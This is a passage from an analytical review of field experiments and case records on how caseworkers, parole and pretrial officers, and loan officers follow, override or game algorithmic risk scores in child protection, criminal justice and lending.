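*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a second child-protection trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score had a more conventional effect than in the first trial, leading to more foster care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changing little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps grew.

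Fewer later reports may mean that children were safer, but foster care can also change the chance that somebody makes a report even if the danger stays the same, because the child lives with different adults and may see different teachers and doctors. Grimon and Mills found that hospital records and new reports showed different results in Colorado, so hospital data are a valuable check on reports.

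The two trials show that similar information can work in different ways. In Northampton County, the score changed how much intervention high-risk children received, while in Colorado it seems to have changed which children teams chose at every level of risk. The adherence rate would reflect only the first effect.

### Predictions that job centres ignored

A third response is to ignore the advice, as caseworkers largely did in an early trial in Swiss job centres. In *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) tested software that predicted how each unemployed person would fare under each available programme and suggested the best one. A randomly selected half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received the predictions but kept full discretion over the choice of programme. The researchers concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to use such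 a system.

The Swiss software estimated which option would help a person most, which is closer to what a caseworker needs to know than the Colorado score, which gave only a level of risk. Yet the Colorado teams consulted their tool, while the Swiss caseworkers mostly set theirs aside, so the usefulness of a prediction in principle does not determine whether people use it. In Colorado, managers encouraged teams to look at the score, and teams looked it up during a meeting that took place anyway. The Swiss trial provides little evidence about how good the predictions were, because so few decisions depended on them.

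### One person, two kinds of case

In Dane County and Colorado, the same people decided cases with and without the advice, so what they learned from one kind of case could affect their decisions in the other. Hanson told the researchers that he got better at guessing the withheld scores as he got used to the tool. If his guesses reproduced a third of the report's effect in odd-numbered cases, a true effect of about 20 points would appear as about 13. When a defendant was arrested again, a commissioner might also remember the scores from an earlier, even-numbered case. Imai and colleagues avoided this by using only each person's first arrest in the study, but that does not prevent guessing.

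Grimon and Mills kept each family in the same group for the whole trial, using the mother to track households that split or merged. They also checked whether children without a score fared differently on days when more of the other families had one. They found no sign that they did, but the estimates are imprecise. Workers said they had not consciously changed how they handled cases without a score.

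The Swiss design, which randomised caseworkers instead of cases, avoids most of this spillover, although colleagues can still talk to each other. Dane County had too few commissioners to use it, because comparing Hanson with one colleague would have mainly measured how the two men differ. Thousands of hearings in front of one commissioner give a fairly precise estimate of the tool's effect on him but very little information about anyone else. The Dane County result is consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion from the wider literature that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

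Mixing the two kinds of case also makes habituation harder to study. In Colorado, the reduction in harm was similar for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the trial, but there was no reduction for those who entered in the last quarter. Workers may have stopped paying attention to the score, but more probably the hospital records ended too soon after the last children entered, in June 2022, for a difference to appear.

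The Access to Justice Lab has since started three trials in another state that assign each arrested person, rather than each case, to one group. A defendant who returns under a different case number therefore stays in the same group, but a judge who has seen enough scores may still be able to guess the missing ones.

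## Case records from social workers, job counsellors, prisons and police

Few agencies run trials, but agencies' ordinary files often record what a tool advised and what staff then did. These files can cover more people and more years than a trial. But an override rate calculated from them is hard to interpret because it has no comparison group. One of the most informative studies depended on a fault that showed caseworkers the wrong scores.

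### Screening calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff handle telephone reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, including physical and sexual abuse. For other reports, such as neglect or truancy, the county can investigate or close the case. Of the 15,768 reports the hotline received in 2017, 11,751 were in this second group, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

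A call screener typically spends 30 to 60 minutes on a report, taking down the allegation, looking up the family's records and clicking to generate a score from 1 to 20. For each child, the first version of the tool predicted the risk of placement in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the risk of another report if it did not. The screener saw only the highest score for any child in the family. The screener then made a recommendation to a supervisor, who decided.

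A foster-care score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in". Supervisors could still close these cases, but they had to justify it in writing and the county reviewed their overrides. They closed many of them anyway. The county's figures for December 2016 to November 2018 are:

| Score category | Investigated | Share of investigated cases accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
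| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% |

Supervisors overrode 39% of the tool's strongest recommendations. According to the county, many of these cases involved older children with long histories in the system, and staff did not think the current allegations amounted to abuse or neglect. Hospital data showed that such children did face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The county did not conclude that the tool was wrong about them, and it wanted to find them help outside the child-protection system. Staff may have accepted the tool's assessment of the danger but thought an investigation was the wrong response.

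The reported override rate varies by source and period. The county gives 37% for the tool's first full year. If the second year had about as many flagged cases, its rate must have been about 41% to produce the two-year figure of 39%, which would be a slight rise in overrides. A later summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites an early study that found a rate of about a quarter.

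The advice has also changed. In November 2018 the county dropped the prediction of new reports and added a low-risk default, which was to close a case if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. By April 2024 this default covered cases with scores up to 12 in which every child was at least 7. Screeners now see a "low-risk" label instead of a number for these cases, and a "high-risk" label for cases with a score of 18 or more and a child under 16. Supervisors still override both defaults "regularly", but override rates from 2017 and 2024 would measure responses to different advice.

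The tool still appears to be in use in 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, was online in late October and describes the tool in the present tense.

### Wrong scores on the screen

For part of the tool's first years, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores staff should have seen, so they could check whether staff followed the displayed score or the risk it was supposed to measure. Their data cover 11,802 reports between August 2016 and December 2017 in which staff had a choice. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

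Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those where the label was wrong. The difference was larger when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

Screeners evidently did not simply follow the score they were shown. But screeners who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern. The correct score summarises records they could read for themselves, so decisions based on those records would match it better than a faulty score. To show that screeners used the tool and also caught its mistakes, the researchers needed evidence that the tool had changed decisions.

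Before the tool launched, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the "mandatory" label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, and the rate rose sharply in the month the tool arrived. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

Another result makes the 13-point rise harder to explain. Among cases that should have had the "mandatory" label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. If high scores on the screen had caused the rise, staff should have investigated a smaller share of the cases whose displayed scores were too low. The tool's arrival may have made staff search all families' records more carefully, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference. The county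 thought the defaults had added "only minimal" agreement with the model, which could be true even if the tool as a whole had a larger effect.

Staff did not catch every mistake, and they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases. According to the county's figures, they investigated 47% of high-scoring cases without the label, so a false label may have led to some unnecessary investigations. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and the wrongly labelled cases may have looked more worrying in other ways.

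The outcomes of the investigations support the screeners' judgement. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, but only 15% of the others. Investigators never see the score, so they could not have been copying it. But these outcomes exist only for families that staff chose to investigate, so they can't show how many children in danger the screeners missed.

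The recalculated scores are also an imperfect guide to which original scores were wrong. Some records changed for ordinary reasons after the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged abuser. A screener who had heard the right name from the caller would then seem to have detected a software fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two reasons why staff may have coped well. Staff could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. People hired since then may not have the same skill, so a repeat of the fault today could have a different result, even with the same override rules.

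### The racial gap with and without the workers

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues published a study concluding that Allegheny's workers reduced racial disparities that the tool would have produced on its own. The county then pointed out problems with the data, including unreliable identification numbers for children, and supplied a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. These are the corrected investigation rates for cases in which staff had a choice:

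| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Under the hypothetical "tool alone" rule, every child in the high-risk band would be investigated, including those with the "mandatory" label. The gap under that rule is 10.8 points wider than in the workers' decisions. The difference was 11 points in the original study, so the correction barely changed its main result.

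The rule would also investigate about 59% of the Black and white children in the data, compared with the workers' 47%. A rule that investigated every "mandatory" case and enough randomly chosen high-risk cases to match the workers' 47% would have a gap of about 15.5 points, calculated from the published counts. The higher number of investigations therefore explains only a little over 2 of the 10.8 points.

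The racial gap in investigations would narrow even if workers ignored race entirely, because they follow the score loosely. If they investigated children of both races at the rates the county reports for each score category, which are 61%, 47%, 42% and 31%, Black children would still be investigated more often because their scores are higher on average, but only at about 49% against 45%. That 4-point gap is smaller than the one the workers produced, so the narrowing is not evidence that they departed from the score in favour of Black families. The calculation does not prove that workers were harsher towards Black children with the same score either, because it combines figures for slightly different periods and groups.

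The workers' gap also barely changed after the tool arrived. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) compares two other evaluations that found larger improvements. Stanford researchers commissioned by the county estimated that the tool and related policy changes reduced the racial gap in investigations by 32%, though this was not statistically significant. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used reports that the tool could not affect as a comparison group, estimated a 46% reduction. For the highest-risk cases, they estimated that the gap fell from 10.6 points to 1.8.

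These results are compatible with the finding that the tool alone would have had the widest gap. The evaluations compared workers who had the tool to workers who didn't, while Cheng's group compared workers to full automation. A tool can make workers more consistent and still produce large disparities if it decides alone.

The correction overturned one result. The original study found that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but with the new data the workers were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They also note that an investigation can affect whether a child later enters foster care, which is the outcome used to judge the prediction.

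### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers decide how closely to supervise people released from prison. In Georgia, the recommendation was standard supervision for a risk score of 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised, the strictest level, for 9 or 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off. Powell worked for the state agency that supervises parolees.

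Officers overrode 26% of the recommendations, apparently somewhat more often to relax the recommended supervision (1,254 cases) than to tighten it (941). These counts come from adding up a table that divides the cases by recommended level. The study's summary table gives them the other way round, but its labels seem to be swapped, because only the counts given here reproduce its averages.

Within three years, police rearrested 62% of the people whose officers had followed the advice, 63% of those who got lighter supervision than advised and 55% of those who got stricter supervision. After adjusting for various characteristics, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that harsher overrides reduced rearrests by 5 to 8 percentage points and that lenient overrides had no clear effect. If that is right, officers found people who benefited from extra supervision and saved effort on others without making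 the public less safe.

The evidence for a causal effect is weak because the study's main analysis compares parolees who received an override with those who did not, and officers did not choose whom to override at random. The study describes the assignment of officers to parolees as random, which would allow a comparison between the caseloads of officers who override often and those who rarely do, much like the comparisons between bail judges.

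The parolees with harsher overrides had served 2.5 years in prison on average, compared with 1.7 years for those whose officers followed the advice. They had more arrests for violence but fewer for property and drug offences, and fewer felony arrests overall. Officers may have reacted to the seriousness of past crimes while choosing people who were less likely to be arrested again for anything. Stricter supervision would then look effective even if it did nothing. The lower number of felony arrests casts doubt on Assamidanov and Powell's argument that the bias runs the other way because officers presumably tighten supervision for people they consider riskier.

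### When a decision-maker can afford to override

Most models of overrides treat each case separately, but a caseworker may have to ration overrides because supervisors tolerate only so many or because the alternative to the recommended action is scarce. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this as a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. In this model, the caseworker should override only if the benefit today is greater than the expected value of keeping the override for later.

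A hypothetical caseworker has one override to use over two days. On each day, an override has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, a 45% chance of bringing a gain of 2 and a 5% chance of bringing a gain of 10. An override saved for tomorrow is worth 0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 on average, so the caseworker should use it today if it would bring a gain of 2. If the rare gain were 100 instead of 10, the saved override would be worth 5.9, and the caseworker should let today's gain of 2 go. The choice depends on how large the rare gains are relative to the ordinary ones. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by the same amount does not change the choice, because the value of waiting rises in proportion.

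Two caseworkers with the same opinion of a tool could therefore override it at different rates. A caseworker who sees an occasional emergency has reason to save overrides for it, and would look more compliant for most of the year.

The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offered more support but had fewer places. They had no algorithmic advice. The researchers used a short decision tree to infer the caseworkers' usual rule from 34 facts about each household, then counted departures from it as overrides.

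When more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to override the usual rule and send a household to a shelter. A typical increase in departures reduced the odds by 19%. Overrides in general were more common on Mondays, with odds 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday.

This fits the model, but it also has simpler explanations. A caseworker can't place a family in housing that is full, so some of these overrides may not have been choices. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that on Mondays staff may see households whose problems worsened over the weekend. They inferred the rule afterwards, so a departure from it may also reflect an ordinary consideration that the decision tree left out. The study is better evidence that decisions depend on available places than that people consciously ration their disagreements with a tool. Allegheny's stable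 investigation rate suggests a similar limit, since a supervisor with too few investigators must close some cases that the tool flags.

Overriding an algorithm may also take time or expose the person who does it to blame. A job counsellor who rejects a computer's profile of a client spends time that could have gone to the next client. A police officer who lowers the estimated danger to a woman could face a disciplinary inquiry or a lawsuit if her partner then attacks her.

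Requiring a justification probably discourages some overrides, but it does not always make people follow the algorithm. Allegheny's supervisors had to explain their overrides in writing and still rejected more than a third of the "mandatory" labels. They could compare the score with a screener's account of the call and the family's records, and they were used to making the decision themselves. A job counsellor who had only a client's answers to a questionnaire would have much less information to compare with a score.

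### Overrides missing from the records

An official who dislikes a recommendation can sometimes change it before anyone records it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, most of them in Virginia, and observed pretrial work in eight jurisdictions. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score and send the court a recommendation to release or detain. An officer who formally overrides the recommendation must give the court a written reason. Many interviewees also described ways to influence the score itself, some of which leave no trace.

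One of the risk factors is employment, defined as working at least 20 hours a week or being a primary caregiver. An officer told Riley that he did not care whether a job came with tax papers, because he thought the question was meant to establish whether work gave the person's time some structure. A colleague who demanded proof of employment could give the same defendant a different score. If both officers accepted the recommendations they received, the records would show perfect adherence, even though one of them had in effect chosen the advice through his scoring.

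Staff can also act before the tool produces a score. In late 2017, Allegheny County's call screeners were short-staffed and overwhelmed by calls, so they began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool. Some of the reports they had judged probably not serious received high scores a week or two later. The county's Department of Human Services discovered this largely by luck and has since monitored how long each step takes. An override rate would not have revealed these delays, because staff had not yet received any advice to override.

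### Deference or agreement?

Even complete records of overrides leave a basic ambiguity. Consider two invented offices that each handle 1,000 cases and override the tool in 30 of them:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have made the recommended decision anyway | 970 | 750 |
| Would have decided differently but followed the advice | 0 | 220 |
| Overrode the advice | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

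The tool changes nothing in Office A and more than a fifth of the decisions in Office B. Office B's staff may be rubber-stamping the tool's advice, which is the usual complaint about a 3% override rate. That complaint would be wrong about Office A, whose staff reach almost all the same conclusions by themselves. If the tool is better than the staff, deferring to it may improve Office B's decisions.

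A low overall override rate can also hide frequent disagreement about the cases that matter most. Suppose a prison tool rates 90 of 100 prisoners as low risk and staff override three ratings. The override rate is 3%, but if all three overrides concern the ten prisoners with higher ratings, staff have rejected 30% of the tool's warnings. Agencies should publish the rate separately for each recommendation and each direction of override.

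To distinguish the two offices, researchers need to know what staff would have decided without the advice. An agency could ask staff to enter a provisional decision before the score appears and then record whether they change it. Or it could withhold the score in randomly chosen cases, as in the child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills. But staff may put less thought into a provisional decision that does not count, and experienced staff can learn to guess a hidden score.

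An easier test is to use existing records for a regression discontinuity at a score where overriding the tool starts to take more work. In the first version of Allegheny's tool, a supervisor could close a case with a foster-care score of 17 without special justification, but had to write a justification to close one with a score of 18. If the share of cases investigated jumped between those scores, it would mean that some supervisors were responding to the label or the paperwork.

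Faults like Allegheny's show whether people can tell good advice from bad, which this test does not. An agency could look for such faults by recalculating old scores after every software correction. It could also log whether staff opened the underlying file before accepting a recommendation. This would help distinguish a counsellor who accepts 99% of profiles after reading each client's history from one who accepts as many within seconds, although reading the file doesn't guarantee independent thought.

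*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions as they made decisions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score conflicted with their view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors and had too little information about the family's situation. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but they did not object to algorithms on principle. An agency's statistics would count every case in which such a team happened to agree with the tool as adherence.

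## Field experiments and loan records at lenders

A lender usually learns within a year or two whether approving a loan was a mistake, and can work out how much the mistake cost. That makes lending a good place to study whether overrides improve decisions, although selective labels remain a problem because the lender doesn't see whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Loan records can also show how paying officers by loan volume affects what they do.

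### A slider for trade credit

A supplier that lets customers pay after delivery is lending them money, and has to decide how much each customer may owe. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that used Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. Credit2B turns each prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to assess by hand.

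From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could adjust the recommended credit line with a slider on the customer's page. Credit2B told these suppliers to use the slider if they had private information about the customer. The other half still saw a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The slider made overrides easier. Many suppliers had to file Credit2B's report with each loan approval, and some employees needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report, so the report matched the approved loan. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the experiment reduced the difficulty of overriding without changing anyone's information.

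The researchers measured how far each loan departed from Credit2B's recommendation. If Credit2B recommended $10,000 and the supplier lent $14,000, the deviation was 40%. Deviations grew by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Credit2B did not save the slider's position, so this figure is based on the amounts suppliers lent.

Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved money towards customers with lower scores. The largest deviations were for private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data, and for companies that bought from many competing suppliers.

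Over the next two months, the share of lending that became overdue fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate credit agency, improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. The benefit came from private companies without a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn page. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with such a page.

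Private information is a plausible explanation. Suppliers were more likely to have written a comment about a customer when they departed far from the recommendation. One supplier noted that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". Suppliers also deviated more for new customers than for old ones, which surprised the researchers. Suppliers explained that they investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past transactions to learn from.

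The size of the gain is less certain. Costello and colleagues fixed each supplier's mix of customers in December and measured how those customers' payments and scores changed afterwards. Suppliers with the slider had just moved money towards customers with low scores, which tend to recover a little by themselves, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The researchers also did not preregister the subgroups, although a separate machine-learning search was meant to guard against picking favourable ones.

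The experiment compares some discretion with more discretion, not people with a machine acting alone. Suppliers without the slider could still deviate from the recommendation within their employers' rules, and loans in the data differed from it by 62% on average.

### Accepting a worse risk for a sale

Discretion increased credit risk where suppliers competed for a customer. When the supplier had the slider, more of these customers' debts became overdue and their Experian scores fell by 1.2 points more. These overrides were mistakes if the purpose of an override is to predict payment.

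But a supplier also wants to sell its goods, and generous credit attracts buyers. If an order brings a profit of $2,000 when the customer pays and a loss of $8,000 when it doesn't, the supplier should accept any risk of non-payment below 20%. If winning the order also brings $1,000 of profit on later sales, whether or not this bill is paid, the limit rises to 30%, because 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 8,000 + 1,000 = 0. A model that predicts only late payment leaves out those later sales.

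Total orders grew by 68% more among suppliers with the slider, which fits this explanation. But the order data do not identify customers, so the researchers could not check whether the extra orders came from those that received risky credit. Total lending did not rise, which also makes such a large increase hard to explain. The evidence that discretion increased credit risk in competitive cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra sales made up for it.

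### Seeing the algorithm's reasons

Making it easier to override an algorithm helps only if people can tell when to do so. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's advice. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the reasons for the recommendation. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, and the size of the improvement depended on the combination of information and reasons that evaluators were given.

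Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Tian Lu, presents the result as a reason to encourage loan officers to question AI. However, Lu says the experiment varied what evaluators could see. Showing them the reasons helped them choose better cases in which to disagree, but did not substantially increase how often they disagreed.

The most useful warning sign was self-contradiction, the researchers' term for advice whose stated reasons conflicted with each other or did not fit the case. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant but list a steady income and low debts as its main reasons. Evaluators were more likely to override such advice, and those overrides were more likely to be right. Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm more often when its advice merely differed from their own judgement, but this did not improve their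 decisions.

The algorithm was highly accurate, so the improvement came from a small number of corrections. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. According to Lu, the corrections mostly prevented wrongful rejections and did not significantly increase the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

### Working differently because a score is coming

Advice can also change how people work before they see it. BancaMia, a bank in Colombia, makes small loans to businesses that have no audited accounts. A loan officer visits the business and estimates its income, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch. A committee, usually including the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists, then discusses the application. If the committee cannot decide, it sends the officer back for more information or refers the case to a regional manager, whose time costs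 the bank much more.

The bank had built a credit score from the information in its own application files. In eight branches, Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, randomly assigned applications to three groups as the committee began to discuss them:

- The committee decided without a score.
- The committee saw the score before deciding.
- The committee recorded a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

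Committees reached a decision on 89% of applications when they had no score. Giving them a score raised that share by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the number of undecided cases by about two-fifths. Committees also spent about 45 seconds (16%) longer on each application when they had a score, so it did not replace effort, as it would if people used it to avoid reading the file.

The share of applications with a decision was higher in the third group than in the first, by 3.9 points before anyone had seen the score and by 5.2 points afterwards. Three-quarters of the increase therefore came from committees expecting to see the score. Committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score.

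One possible reason is blame, since a member who approves a doubtful loan can later point to the score if the borrower defaults. Members may also have wanted to avoid recommending a friend whose score would turn out to be poor. Paravisini and Schoar could not identify the mechanism, but pay is an unlikely one because bonuses did not depend on the scores. Some of the 3.9 points may also be unrelated to the score, because a provisional decision is easier to make than a final one and committees in the first group could not make provisional decisions. However, people who decided carelessly would probably have changed their minds more often.

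The difference between applications with and without a score was about 8 points in the first month and had disappeared by the third. Committees had begun to reach more decisions on applications without a score, apparently because they had learned to guess it from the file. The commissioner in Dane County described the same kind of learning. An evaluator who saw only the shrinking difference might wrongly conclude that committees had lost interest in the score.

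Loans in the randomised groups defaulted at similar rates, so the experiment did not show that the additional decisions were better. When the researchers compared the eight branches with similar branches elsewhere, they found fewer defaults and higher profits where committees had the score. That comparison avoids the problem of committees learning to guess, but it is reliable only if the other branches are a fair match.

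### Car loans without a human underwriter

When a large American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013, it randomly assigned each application to either the new system or its human underwriters, who decided whether to lend and on what terms. Unlike the experiments above, this one compared lending decisions made with and without people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than the underwriters' loans.

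In an earlier presentation, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported that about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans. The profit rate was 26.4% on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the machine's. The machine's loans had annual interest rates 0.44 points higher, and its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default. These results are per completed loan. Because lenders compete for a dealer's business, a lender that charges more may earn more on each loan but make fewer loans.

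The largest difference between the machine's loans and those of human underwriters appeared just below a lending limit. If a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Human underwriters made many loans just under this limit. The borrowers had lower credit scores, higher debts and more bankruptcies, but the underwriters gave them unusually low interest rates. After three years, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points, or 38%, lower for the machine's loans than for the human underwriters'.

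Jansen and colleagues suggest that underwriters tried to win deals by offering risky borrowers an attractive price on loans just below the limit. Each of these loans complied with the lender's rule.

The machine's advantage was also greater for complex applications, meaning those where default was hardest to predict. For simple, low-risk loans, people and the machine did about equally well. These results seem to conflict with the trade-credit experiment, in which people helped most with customers for whom the model had the least information.

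When a case is difficult for a model, people have an advantage only if they have relevant information that the model lacks. A supplier that has dealt with a small company may know about its next order or why it pays late. But an underwriter who receives an application from a dealership may have little information beyond the file, however hard the file is to interpret.

### People, then AI, then both

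At a lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers assessed small-business borrowers from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky customers enough to cover their defaults. It also faced more competition and wanted to reach businesses that are harder to assess from ordinary data.

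Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They did not compare the three periods, so the company's return to human decisions is not evidence that people did better than the AI alone. In the current system, an officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour, then sets the size, interest rate and length of the credit line. The AI had advised rejection for 61% of the loans in the study. The officers' terms were also more generous:

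| | AI recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Average length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The researchers estimate that the officers' terms produced an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. But officers reduced the estimated profit on 43% of loans, and their worst changes reduced it by more than their best changes raised it.

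The average advantage depends heavily on how the calculation treats loan size. Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan for a year at 18% and the officer lends 160,000 at 14.5%. If the borrower repays everything at the end, the interest is 18,000 yuan under the AI's terms and 23,200 under the officer's, so the officer seems to add 5,200. But the AI's terms leave 60,000 yuan unlent. If the company could lend that to another customer at 14.5%, it would earn another 8,700, for a total of 26,700 yuan, which is more than it earns under the officer's terms.

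The calculation also assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default under either set of terms. For loans that the AI advised rejecting, it assumes that the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to somebody else at the previous month's average rate. Few borrowers in the data failed to repay their principal, partly because the company pursues debts aggressively, including by contacting borrowers' relatives. This makes larger loans more likely to look like good decisions than they would at lenders that often lose the whole amount.

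The differences in officers' contribution to profit between loans are more informative than the average. Chen and colleagues used officers' written comments to identify facts that the AI lacked. When an officer had noted that the borrower's family would help with repayment, the officer's contribution was about 0.5 yuan higher per 100 yuan lent. It was similarly higher when the officer had explained a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. It was about 1 yuan lower when officer and borrower came from the same town, and 0.7 yuan lower when the officer was behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, which the company displayed on a large screen.

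Officers also did worse with borrowers who had loans from other institutions. The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithms even when they perform better, and one officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But a borrower's other loans don't show how the officer feels about algorithms. Officers may just find several overlapping debts hard to assess, as the car underwriters apparently found complex files.

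In July 2024, the company began evaluating officers equally on the default rate of their recent loans and the number they approved. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects was associated with larger gains, and the penalty for sharing a hometown was no longer statistically significant. But the effect of falling behind colleagues grew worse, as did the measures of algorithm aversion and fatigue. The company reorganised its lending departments at about the same time, so it is hard to attribute any one change to the new evaluation policy.

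These records contain only approved loans, because privacy law prevented the company from keeping rejected applications. They therefore omit cases in which an officer refused a loan the AI had recommended, although the company told the researchers that such cases were rare.

Discretion seems to have helped when a lender's staff could point to a specific fact or contradiction, such as a relative who would repay the debt or a recommendation that contradicted the reasons given for it. It worked less well when staff had a personal reason to approve, or when a case was difficult and they had no extra information about it. A lender could test this by asking officers to record the reason for an override before the outcome is known, then comparing repayment by type of reason.

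### Mortgage denials and race

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses American mortgage applications to examine whether loan officers treat racial groups differently, which the Chinese data do not show. American lenders commonly submit applications to automated underwriting systems that do not use race, so the researchers could compare the lender's decision with a race-blind recommendation for the same applicant.

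Minority applicants had lower credit scores on average and borrowed more relative to the value of the home, and the automated systems were less likely to recommend approving them. These and other recorded differences explained most of the gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

The remaining gap could arise because loan officers overrode favourable recommendations more often for minority applicants, or because they saw risks that the researchers did not. The automated recommendations help to separate these explanations. Suppose the automated system refuses 10% of white applicants and 11% of Black applicants who look identical in the researchers' data. Because the system is not given applicants' race, the extra percentage point must come from other information in the applications that is missing from that data. If loan officers saw the same information, it could explain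 part of the gap in their decisions too.

The researchers found evidence of such missing risk factors and concluded that they account for at least some of the 1 to 2 points. The rest could still be discrimination, since the test does not measure every fact available to an officer. It also excludes people whom a lender discouraged from applying.

### Changing the answers until the score passes

Unlike people who only receive advice from an algorithm, loan officers at one large European bank could not override it. The computer automatically rejected any consumer loan whose rating fell below the cut-off. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 applications to this bank between May 2008 and June 2010, and found that officers could still get a loan through by changing the information and asking for a new rating.

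The rating ran from 1, the best, to 24. It combined an outside credit score, personal characteristics such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. The bank estimated the probability of default as

1 / (1 + exp(*α* + sum of the scores)),

where *α* is a constant, so a higher score on any part lowered the estimated risk. An officer could do little about a customer's age or outside credit score. The financial score depended on figures that the officer typed in.

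Officers earned a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. Getting a loan past the cut-off was worth about 20 times as much to them as improving the rating of an acceptable loan by one step. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least once a week.

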